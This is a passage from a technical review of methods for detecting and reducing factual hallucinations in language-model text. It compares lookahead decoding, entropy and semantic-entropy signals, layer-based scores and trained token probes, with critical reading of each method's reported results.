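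The figure of "over 6 times less compute" is relative to SelfCheckGPT, which processed 298.5 tokens per fact, compared with 47.1 for HalluCana. Plain generation needed only 7.8, about a sixth of HalluCana's total. Most of the extra tokens in HalluCana are in trial passages that the system discards. Some of this waste seems avoidable, because the winning branch is often exactly what the model would write next anyway. Wan and colleagues suggested that a lookahead system could store its trial texts and reuse the good ones.

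Results were weaker for a second model, Flan-UL2, which Google released in 2023. Its FActScore was 21.6% with plain generation, 29.0% with the pre-generation filter, and 32.1% with both the filter and lookahead. But adding lookahead cut the share of requests answered from 57.3% to 46.1% and lowered the quality index from 0.61 to 0.59. The filter alone gave most of the gain in FActScore with about a fifth of the computation.

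### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues switched off one part at a time and repeated the test on the 183 biographies they had used for tuning. They kept the pre-generation filter on throughout.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per answer | Requests answered | Tokens per fact | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.7% | 14.8 | 48.6% | 48.7 | 1.52 |
| Tests at every token | 36.4% | 10.5 | 16.4% | 133.4 | 0.70 |
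| No removal of branches | 25.3% | 19.7 | 66.7% | 50.9 | 0.63 |
| Removal only, probe score not combined with probability | 32.9% | 14.1 | 49.7% | 48.8 | 0.90 |
| No extension to eight tokens | 40.9% | 16.9 | 33.3% | 12.8 | 1.44 |

Testing at every token left the system with almost no output, because each test is another chance to remove good options by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of tests wrongly remove all three candidates and so stop the text. A text with 30 tests would then avoid a false stop 55% of the time, and one with 100 tests only 13% of the time. Besides saving time, the entropy check keeps the number of tests low enough for an imperfect probe to be usable.

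Without the removal rule, the answers became longer and much less accurate, even though the probe's score still influenced every tested choice. If all three candidates lead to false statements, ranking them only finds the least bad one. Combining the scores also helped. When the system only removed branches and then followed the model's probabilities, the average FActScore barely changed, but the index fell sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the longer answers had become much less accurate than the short ones, which an average over answers does not show.

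In the last row, the probe judges each candidate immediately, without a trial passage. The answers had the highest FActScore of all and contained more facts, with about a quarter of the computation, and the index was almost as high as for the full system. But only a third of the requests got an answer. The trial passages seem mainly to prevent false alarms, since a probe trained on complete statements has little information after a single token. A lower removal threshold might have recovered some of the lost answers without trial passages.

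### How far the result carries

In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues examined, Falcon-7B-Instruct got three in four facts wrong, compared with about one in eleven for GPT-4o. A hypothetical probe that removes 60% of false branches and 20% of true ones would remove nine false branches for each true one at Falcon's error rate. At GPT-4o's error rate, the same probe would remove more than three true branches for each false one. A current model would therefore need a much better probe for this method to be worthwhile. Lookahead similarly had little room to improve summaries that were already 98% free of errors.

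Li and colleagues tested the system on only one kind of long text, biographies. These suit a method that looks eight tokens ahead because they consist largely of short, separate facts. In an explanation of a medical treatment or a legal argument, judging a statement may require several sentences.

Li and colleagues did not measure fluency in this test because they had no automatic measure for it. Instead, they print three sample biographies and describe them as fluent except where the system forced a full stop, which happens in two of the three. One, about a writer named David Galloway, ends with the words "writing professionally for over 10 years and has." An obviously broken sentence is arguably better than a smooth false one, but it could not be used in a product. The same biography is also safer partly because it is vaguer, mentioning travel, food and culture instead of the long list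 of newspapers that plain generation had attributed to Galloway.

Some errors also remain. The sample about the rapper Iggy Azalea lists *Reclassified* as a mixtape from around 2010, but it is a 2014 reissue of her first album.

### Judging a sentence by what might follow it

HalluCana needs the model's hidden states, whereas *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* uses trial continuations and needs only the text. A second model, the detector, reads a finished sentence and writes several sentences that could come next. It then rereads the original sentence with each continuation in turn and judges whether the original is accurate. The final score is the average over all continuations. The method works one step later than HalluCana because it helps judge sentences that are already written and does not choose the words of new ones.

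The method relies on the tendency of errors to cluster, and it can work whether or not one error causes another. The continuations may also help for a simpler reason, because they make the detector write out more of the information it has about the subject. The method improved results even on a set of isolated statements, where it also raised the AUC of a fact-checker based on web search and GPT-4o from 0.886 to 0.917.

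Continuations improve detection consistently, but the gains are small. The tests used three open detectors with 7 to 12 billion parameters and four continuations per sentence. When the detector was simply asked whether a sentence was accurate, continuations raised the average AUC over six datasets from 0.689 to 0.711 for Llama 3.1, from 0.599 to 0.632 for Gemma 3 and from 0.674 to 0.694 for Qwen 2.5. They also improved SelfCheckGPT by 0.006 to 0.030. The largest gains, of up to 0.059, were for a method that looks for contradictions between alternative versions of a sentence. This method had the lowest scores without continuations.

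These averages include the isolated statements, which are easy to judge. On biographies written by GPT-3, the test material closest to long-form generation, Llama's AUC with the simple question rose from 0.621 to 0.653. A detector at that level would still miss many errors or flag many true sentences.

Four continuations are together about four times as long as the sentence being tested, and the detector must judge each one separately. This takes far more computation than running a probe, but less than SelfCheckGPT requires for long passages. On one dataset, Llama used about 43 tokens for each continuation and 318 for each of SelfCheckGPT's alternative passages. Replacing some of the alternative passages with continuations could give the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

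Looking further ahead usually helped a little more than writing more versions of the next sentence. Averaged over the three detectors, its AUC was higher on four of the six datasets, by 0.008 to 0.021. Lu and colleagues instead found that looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best, but their trial passages had to match what the model would really write, whereas here any plausible continuation can serve as evidence. The continuations must still contain some information. Qwen 2.5 often produced repeated filler such as "Sure!", and on the GPT-3 biographies it gained nothing from looking further ahead.

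### Looking ahead at lower cost

Some methods from 2026 try to avoid generating trial passages that go unused. One option is to use text that the system produces anyway. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) trains the small model to stick closely to a supplied document. When the small model is confident and disagrees strongly with the large model, the system shifts the large model's probabilities towards the small model's choice. With Qwen3-14B as the large model, an automatic faithfulness score for long answers rose from 59.7 to 90.9 on one dataset, and generation took 22% less time than without the method.

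However, Chen and colleagues address faithfulness to a source document, and their approach does not carry over easily to facts about the world. A small model can learn to follow a document better than a large model does, but it usually stores fewer facts.

Reasoning models also produce text in advance, because they write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train such models to add reliability estimates to this reasoning and to prioritize reliable content in the final answer. Across five tests of long answers, they report that factuality improved by up to 13% and generation time fell by up to 37%. As in lookahead, the model explores possible statements before it commits to any, but this method requires retraining the model and relies on the model's own estimates, whereas HalluCana uses a separate probe.

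The cheapest option is to score the candidate tokens without continuing them at all. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, start from a signal inside the model. They switch off part of the computation in a group of neighbouring layers and measure how much the probability of a token drops:

δ = log p(token) − log p(token with those layers' contribution removed)

If a token's probability falls from 20% to 2%, for example, δ is about 2.3. The researchers chose the layers whose removal most reduced the probability of correct answers to factual questions. δ is close to zero for words such as "the" and "of". It is higher for names and numbers, and more often unusually high for false ones, so a false token can depend on these layers even more than a true one.

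Computing δ directly would require running the model twice for every token, so Ryu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate δ from one hidden state and the candidate token. Their system, DESCAPE, gives a bonus to candidates with a moderately high estimate and a penalty to those with a very high one. In one illustration, the model ranks the wrong country, Finland, first, and the penalty changes the choice to Estonia. Generation took 1.10 times as long as usual.

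On biographies, DESCAPE raised the FActScore of Llama 3.1 8B from 47.1% to 67.2%, a much larger gain than HalluCana's. But it hardly changed the scores of two other models of similar size, which rose from 47.0% to 47.9% for Mistral 7B and from 40.7% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Plain beam search did slightly better than DESCAPE on both of these models. The main results don't include the number of facts per biography, so some of Llama's 20-point gain may come from stating fewer facts.

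Its results on short questions were also mixed. Exact matches with the reference answers rose from 35.7% to 39.8% on TriviaQA but fell from 10.1% to 1.8% on Natural Questions. Word overlap on Natural Questions fell much less, from 25.2 to 23.4, which suggests that the method mostly changed how Llama phrased its answers. Because δ measures how strongly a token depends on certain layers, not whether it is true, the thresholds that separate normal values from suspicious ones may need to be set separately for each model.

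## What do word probabilities and changes between layers reveal during writing?

Next-token probabilities require the least extra computation of any signal of a possible error, because the model calculates them anyway. HalluCana uses their entropy only to decide where to run a test, but other methods treat high entropy itself as a sign of error. Those methods need no examples labelled true or false, which take a lot of work to collect for long text.

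### Why token entropy misleads

A detector can use the probability p of the token the model wrote, usually expressed as surprisal, −log₂ p. Surprisal is 1 bit when p is 50% and 3.3 bits when p is 10%. The entropy of the next-token distribution is available slightly earlier, before the software picks a token.

Entropy can mislead, as two examples with invented probabilities show. Suppose a model has written "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in" and gives "physics" and "chemistry" 50% each. The entropy is 1 bit, but both continuations are true, because she won both prizes. Now suppose it has written "Bats are" and gives "blind" 95% and "nocturnal" 5%. The entropy is only 0.3 bits, but the sentence will probably be false. A detector that flags entropy above 0.5 bits would flag the sentence about Curie and miss the one about bats.

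Such false alarms are more common in long text, because entropy also rises whenever the model could accurately write its next sentence about any of several topics.

A detector that judges whole sentences must also combine the values of many tokens. Multiplying probabilities gives longer sentences lower scores. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a 20-token answer only 12%. Averaging avoids this but can hide uncertainty about a single name. If 19 tokens have an entropy of 0.2 bits and one has 3 bits, the average is 0.34 bits, the same as if every token had 0.34 bits.

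In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the average entropy with the highest value in the text. They prove that their method's chance of detecting a hallucination approaches certainty as the text gets longer, but the method still gives only one verdict on the whole text.

Customers of some closed models can also use token entropy. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) presents a detector for question answering that needs only the probabilities of about ten candidates per token. The full version also learns from labelled examples.

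*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) describes a way to estimate two causes of uncertainty separately. It uses the raw scores behind the probabilities to calculate one value for ambiguity in the data and another for missing knowledge. Ideally, the choice between "physics" and "chemistry" would count as ambiguity and not be flagged. Neither value is likely to help in the bats example, because the model gives the wrong word a high probability.

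### Semantic entropy

A model can also be unsure only about wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove this source of false alarms. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Software then groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ q log₂ q

Here q is the probability of each group. Kuhn and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the answers in the group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a simpler version in which q is the share of all answers that fall in the group. This version needs only the text of the answers and works about as well.

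Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model checks this. The small model that Kuhn and colleagues used was right in 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases they checked by hand.

For example, suppose a model answers "Where did Marie Curie die?" ten times. Six answers name Passy (two each of "Passy", "In Passy" and "Passy, France"), three name Paris (two of "Paris" and one of "In Paris") and one names Warsaw. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

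SE = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits

With ten answers, the value can range from 0 to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The table compares this case with two others.

| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six for Passy, three for Paris, one for Warsaw | 2.52 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Ten different wordings of "Passy" | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| "Paris" ten times | 0 bits | 0 bits |

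Semantic entropy avoids a false alarm in the second case but misses an error in the third, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a new attempt may produce a different one.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUC of 0.790 across six open models from 2023 and five collections of questions with sentence-length answers. Ordinary entropy over the same kind of samples scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687. Since the test counted every wrong answer, including those a model gave consistently, many of these models' errors must have been arbitrary.

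Semantic entropy has a much lower AUC on questions that tend to produce the same wrong answer each time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 with five samples on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers were slightly less consistent than right ones, but the difference was too small to separate them.

Grouping can also go wrong. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

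### From short answers to paragraphs

Semantic entropy is slow because the model typically has to write five to ten extra answers for each question, and checking ten answers against each other can take up to 45 comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same accuracy, but it still requires several extra answers per question.

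If a model writes the next sentence of a long text ten times, the versions may differ in meaning even if all of them are true, because one may describe a person's family and another their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compare answers to specific questions instead of whole sentences. One model splits a finished paragraph into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The model that wrote the paragraph then gives three new short answers to each question. For each question, the software calculates the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averages the six results.

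They applied this method to 21 biographies by a 2023 version of GPT-4. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. The method ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUC than a variant in which GPT-4 saw the alternative answers before judging. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

Each claim requires 18 new answers, in addition to writing the questions. That is about 130 answers for one of these biographies, and 1,080 for a biography with 60 facts like those that Zhao and colleagues studied. A system could run the check after each sentence, but not before the claim is complete.

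### Semantic entropy from a single pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state, which avoids sampling repeated answers when the probe is used. For each training question, they store a hidden state from one ordinary answer. They then sample ten more answers, calculate their semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe learns to predict this label, so training doesn't require checking whether the answers are true. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

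The probe can read either the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or the end of the answer. Its predictions were only slightly worse at the prompt. In one test on TriviaQA, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The share of correct answers rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's uncertainty estimates fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

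These probes detected false answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar collections, their AUC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from the hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. The probes may also benefit from shortcuts. For example, one medical collection contained many yes/no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising them.

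The probes were less accurate than full semantic entropy, and they probably share its main weakness. If a model always wrongly answers "Paris", the training label for that question is low entropy, and the probe learns to give that error a low risk score. The evidence for long text is also limited. The "long-form" answers in Kossen and colleagues' tests are single sentences of about 100 characters, so the tests don't show whether a probe can find one doubtful claim among many true ones.

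### The layers behind a factual token

Two newer methods look at how the model arrives at a token. One, DESCAPE by Ryu and colleagues, uses δ, which measures how much a token depends on certain layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research linked the recall of facts to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

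To choose the layers, Ryu and colleagues set the feed-forward outputs to zero in seven neighbouring layers at a time, using trivia questions that each model had answered correctly. The log probability of the correct answer fell most when they did this to layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. This step requires known answers but no false examples. The probe that estimates δ during writing doesn't need true or false labels either, because it learns from measured values of δ.

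The exact bonus and penalty appear in the score that DESCAPE gives each candidate token:

- log p if δ is below 0.5
- log p + 0.3 if δ is from 0.5 up to 3
- log p − 0.5 × (δ − 3) if δ is 3 or higher

Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 50% and a δ of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 30% and a δ of 2. With natural logarithms, "Finland" scores −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69 and "Estonia" scores −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90, so "Estonia" now ranks first. The system adds up these scores as it writes and keeps the five partial texts with the highest totals.

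The table shows results without and with DESCAPE on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, biographies, only Llama improved by more than a point.

| Benchmark and measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share truthful × share informative | 44.4 → 48.5 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 39.7 → 42.2 |
| FreshQA (changing facts and false premises), share with a correct main answer | 33.0 → 33.2 | 33.3 → 34.8 | 29.8 → 31.3 |
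| Natural Questions, word overlap with the reference | 25.2 → 23.4 | 14.9 → 15.7 | 22.9 → 21.3 |
| TriviaQA, word overlap with the reference | 54.6 → 55.6 | 54.4 → 58.8 | 56.0 → 57.3 |

Most of the changes are small. The largest gain on TruthfulQA came from Llama's share of informative answers, which rose from 69.9% to 78.2%, while its share of truthful answers fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%. The other two models improved by one to three points on each measure.

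Llama's answers to Natural Questions also grew from 12 to 44 tokens on average, which explains much of its fall in exact matches. If any answer that contains the reference answer counts as correct, Llama's score is 75.4% without DESCAPE and 75.8% with it.

Two further results raise doubts about how much δ contributes. In a pilot test with 100 prompts, adding the bonus and penalty to DESCAPE's search raised Llama's FActScore for biographies from 57.8% to 61.6%. That is much smaller than the 20-point gain in the main test, although the two tests used different samples. Ryu and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's estimate of δ with the exact value on TruthfulQA. The estimate had raised Mistral's share of truthful answers from 66.3% to 67.6%, but the exact value lowered it to 60.2%. If δ were a reliable sign of error, the exact value should work at least as well as an estimate.

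Ryu and colleagues don't report an AUC for detecting false tokens with δ. They mainly target cases where the model has the right fact available but is about to write a wrong one. For facts the model never learned, they leave detection to future work.

### Changes from layer to layer

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measures how a token's representation changes as it passes through the model. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the method normalises the two hidden states and calculates

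d = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. If the direction stays the same, d is 0, and if the vectors are at right angles, d is 1. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, which gives 31 values per token.

PoP combines these values with a summary of the hidden states from all layers and the change in that summary since the previous token. A small neural network uses these inputs to estimate the probability of error for each token. PoP then averages these probabilities over all tokens and adjusts the result to score the whole answer. Unlike the other methods in this section that use the model's internals, PoP learns directly from answers labelled true or false.

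Badu reports that PoP reached an AUC of 0.755 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy with five samples and 0.558 for ordinary token entropy. On HaluEval, a collection that includes deliberately generated false answers, PoP scored 0.746. PoP increased the time per token from 24.1 to 24.4 milliseconds. When the network received only the changes between layers, its AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.701, compared with 0.672 when it received only the hidden states.

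The test set is too small to establish these differences. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Badu held back 15% of them, about 123, for testing. Badu gives no confidence intervals, but if half the answers were false, an AUC of 0.755 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09. The lead over semantic entropy could therefore easily be chance.

The comparison is also uncertain because Badu's figure of 0.741 for semantic entropy is far above the 0.58 that *The Confidence Manifold* reports for the same dataset, TruthfulQA, and the same number of samples. Different models or labelling rules may explain part of the gap. But the lower figure is easier to explain, because TruthfulQA's questions lead models to make consistent errors.

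Other results in the preprint are hard to reconcile. Badu writes that PoP loses less than 3.5 points of AUC when applied to other models and datasets, but one of the listed losses is 4.3 points. Badu also calls these tests "zero-shot", which normally means without further training, but Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so a network built for Llama's 31 changes between layers would not fit it without modification.

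In another test, shuffling the order of the layers lowered the AUC to 0.583. Badu treats this as evidence that the order matters. But the score is well below the 0.672 that the hidden states achieved without the changes between layers, and shuffling doesn't remove those states. One possible explanation is that the layers were shuffled only after training, which would disrupt almost any detector.

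The idea remains plausible, but one preprint with a small test set doesn't establish that changes between layers reveal more than a good probe on one layer. Badu also states that long documents remain untested.

### What each signal requires

The table compares the signals by what a system needs to use them. The times for DESCAPE and PoP are the developers' own measurements.

| Signal | What it reads | Access needed | Extra computation | Earliest moment |
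|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the next token | Probabilities, at least for the top candidates | Almost none | Before each token is chosen |
| Semantic entropy, short answers | Meanings of several answers to one question | Text only | Usually five to ten extra answers, plus comparisons | After the extra answers, before any answer is shown |
| Semantic entropy, long text | Meanings of new answers about each claim | Text only | 18 short answers per claim, plus writing the questions | After a complete claim |
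| Semantic entropy probe | One hidden state | Hidden states | Almost none after training | At the end of the prompt |
| DESCAPE | Estimated dependence of a token on certain layers | Hidden states and control over token choice | About 10% more time per token | Before each token is chosen |
| PoP | Hidden states of all layers and the changes between them | Hidden states of all layers | About 1% more time per token | As each token is produced |

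## How well do trained probes flag false names, dates and citations as they appear?

Entropy and the measures built on it show how sure a model is rather than whether it is right. A probe can learn to detect errors from long texts in which the false words are marked. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search mark about 22,000 long answers this way, and trained probes that score each token as a model produces it.

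The idea came from work on faithfulness, which is whether a model sticks to the material it is given. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on marked passages from three tasks that require faithfulness. The probes detected errors reliably within a task but transferred poorly to other tasks, and from planted errors to errors the model made itself. Obeso and colleagues therefore had good reason to label text that models had written themselves.

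### Entities instead of claims

Post-hoc fact-checkers usually rewrite a text as a list of separate claims. For example, "She died in Paris in 1934" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris" and "Marie Curie died in 1934". The rewritten claims no longer match particular tokens in the original, so they can't serve as labels for a probe that scores tokens.

An entity such as "Paris" has a fixed position in the token sequence. Obeso and colleagues argue that labelling only entities misses little, because a false claim usually contains an invented or misplaced entity. The labelling instructions require an entity to be correct in its context, so "Paris" counts as false in the sentence about Curie's death even though the city exists.

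Some errors don't fit this scheme because they connect real entities falsely. The labelling model then tends to mark a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Such phrases are a minority. Half of the marked passages have five tokens or fewer, and nine in ten have 13 or fewer.

### How the labelling works

The questions came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and LongFact++, a set ten times as large that Obeso and colleagues wrote because the original often led to vague answers. LongFact++ has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, plus prompts for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark US court cases. Each prompt ends with a request for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers are probably denser in entities and errors than ordinary chatbot answers.

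Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, then read each answer, extracted the entities, searched the web for evidence and labeled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues count the last two as false, so a true but obscure detail that the search can't confirm is marked false in the training data.

The labelling model can itself hallucinate. In one case, it reported an error in a sentence about Accel Partners investing in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. The software removes such cases by discarding any entity that doesn't appear word for word in the answer.

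### How good the labels are

A human annotator used web search to check 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with the labels on 84% of them. With so few entities, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The check covered only entities that the labelling model had picked out, so it could not measure how many errors the model had missed.

In the test with 904 planted errors, the labelling model had a recall of 80.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.8%. It correctly labelled all 729 planted errors that it picked out for checking, but it never picked out the other 175. In training, such passages count as ordinary text, which trains the probe not to flag them. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving tokens inside a marked entity ten times the weight of other tokens.

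Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 of the test answers. The probes' AUC was about 0.01 higher against the new labels, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models does the labelling. However, both models come from the same company and search the same web, so they may share many mistakes. Obeso and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate on real answers than in the test with planted errors, because that test used facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to verify.

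### Training the probe to find the false token

The basic probe is linear, p = σ(w·h + b). It reads the hidden state h near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. For that model, the probe has 4,097 parameters.

A label covers a whole passage, but the error may be in only one of its tokens. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. If training demanded a high score for every token in the passage, the probe would learn to be suspicious of "born in", which also occurs in countless true statements. They therefore combine two terms:

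L = (1 − ω) × Σ a × BCE(y, p) + ω × Σ BCE(y, highest p in the passage)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all marked passages. The label y is 1 for a false passage and 0 for a true one or for ordinary text, and a is the weight of 10 or 1. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the penalty for a bad score, equal to −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0.

Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 (invented numbers). If the date is false, the first term, before weighting, adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, mostly because the harmless words have low scores. The second term uses only the highest score, so it adds 0.11. If the date is true, the second term adds 2.30, because a single high score can cause a false alarm. To keep the second term small, the probe therefore needs only one high score in a false passage, but low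 scores throughout a true one.

ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The first term gives the probe a signal from every token at the start, when it has not yet learned where to look, and the second then concentrates the score on the token that matters.

### Adding adapters without changing the model

A linear probe can use only the information that is already easy to read at one layer. To make the signs of error easier to read, Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. The original weights stay fixed, so an adapter of width 16 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

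The adapters change the hidden states from which the model also produces its text, so training them for detection can damage the answers. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) × L + λ × R

R is either the ordinary next-token prediction loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. λ sets the penalty's weight. The table shows the effect for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 determined the win rate by comparing the adapted model's answers with the original's, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

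| Version | Win rate against the original | MMLU accuracy | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With the KL penalty, the adapters keep nearly all of their advantage in detection and leave the answers about as good as before. Obeso and colleagues recommend this version, but most of their main results, including the AUC of 0.90 for the largest model, come from the version in the third row. That version would make the answers clearly worse if an operator used it to write them. Judging by the smaller model, switching to the version with the KL penalty would lower the AUC by less than 0.01.

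Adapters with a weak penalty had some benefit in a few examples from Llama 3.3 70B, where they made the model more cautious. When asked for a referee's name, the model still gave a wrong one but added that it could not confirm it. These adapters fed a probe at the model's last layer. Obeso and colleagues present the examples as anecdotes.

### Probes against uncertainty

The main comparison used four datasets: LongFact; HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training; TriviaQA; and MATH, a set of competition problems. In the long answers, each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, with recall at a 10% false-positive rate in brackets.

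| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.706 (30%) | 0.645 (24%) | 0.812 (50%) | 0.780 (43%) |
| Token entropy | 0.712 (30%) | 0.647 (24%) | 0.842 (55%) | 0.689 (32%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 (39%) | 0.604 (26%) | 0.810 (55%) | 0.793 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.867 (65%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.948 (86%) | 0.864 (69%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 (72%) | 0.906 (71%) | 0.983 (95%) | 0.875 (65%) |

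On long answers, the probes find about twice as many errors as the uncertainty signals do at the same false-alarm rate. They do as well on the medical questions as on LongFact, so they have learned more than the subjects in the training prompts. On short trivia questions, the uncertainty signals come much closer to the probes. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beats the linear probe on these questions, with an AUC of 0.938 against 0.918.

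The trivia scores are somewhat inflated for every method because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline questions. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times.

The comparison on long text may be unfair to semantic entropy. For each entity, the model received the text up to that point and wrote ten new continuations, which GPT-4.1 grouped by meaning. These continuations can differ in meaning even when all of them are true. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking specific questions about each claim, but Obeso and colleagues did not test that slower version. Their figure of 0.71 therefore shows only that one adaptation of semantic entropy works poorly on long text.

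Asking the model directly is no substitute either. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a given sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task hardly helped. The larger model did clearly better than the smaller, so current models may well judge their own answers more accurately.

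Probes can be trained on little data. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B on only 2,000 labelled answers per model, and reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact. Probes trained only on short answers, which are much cheaper to label, do worse on long ones.

The probe performed similarly across kinds of entity for Llama 3.1 8B, with dates, people and organisations being the most common kinds. Citations don't have a separate score because the software that sorted the entities has no category for them and would split a reference into names, dates and numbers. The probe's accuracy on invented references, which are among the most troublesome errors in legal and scientific work, is therefore unclear.

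Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small multilayer neural network trained on the same published labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B on LongFact, they report that AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.953. But recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gain in AUC. Their table also lists identical AUC and accuracy values to four decimal places, so at least one column is probably wrong. Judging by recall, the extra layers seem to add little.

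### What a score against imperfect labels means

The probe is scored against labels that are partly wrong, which limits the score that even a perfectly accurate detector could get. Suppose that a fifth of the entities in a set of answers are false. At the error rates from the planted-error test, about 44% of the entities labeled "false" would actually be true. A perfectly accurate detector would score these the same as other true entities, so its AUC against the labels would be only about 0.78 (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.5).

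The probe with adapters scored 0.90, which is higher than even a probe that perfectly separated true entities from false ones would score under these assumptions. One possible explanation is that far more than a fifth of the entities were false. If half were, the highest possible score would be about 0.92. Another is that the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the test passages, although Obeso and colleagues expect the opposite. The probe may also have partly learned to predict the labelling model's mistakes, for example by giving high scores to true but obscure details that a web search can't confirm. A larger human check of real answers would help to separate these explanations, because 50 entities are too few.

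### Sixty entities in one answer

Obeso and colleagues summarize their best result on long text as about 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. In an answer with 12 false entities and 48 true ones, the detector would catch about 8 of the errors and miss about 4. It would also flag about 5 true entities, so roughly one alarm in three would be wrong.

If false alarms are independent, the chance that an answer of this kind contains none is 0.9^48, or 0.6%. But they probably cluster in answers about unusual subjects, so somewhat more answers would have none and others would have many.

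The balance gets worse as the model gets better. The table keeps the same rates and changes only the number of false entities.

| False entities among 60 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 11% |

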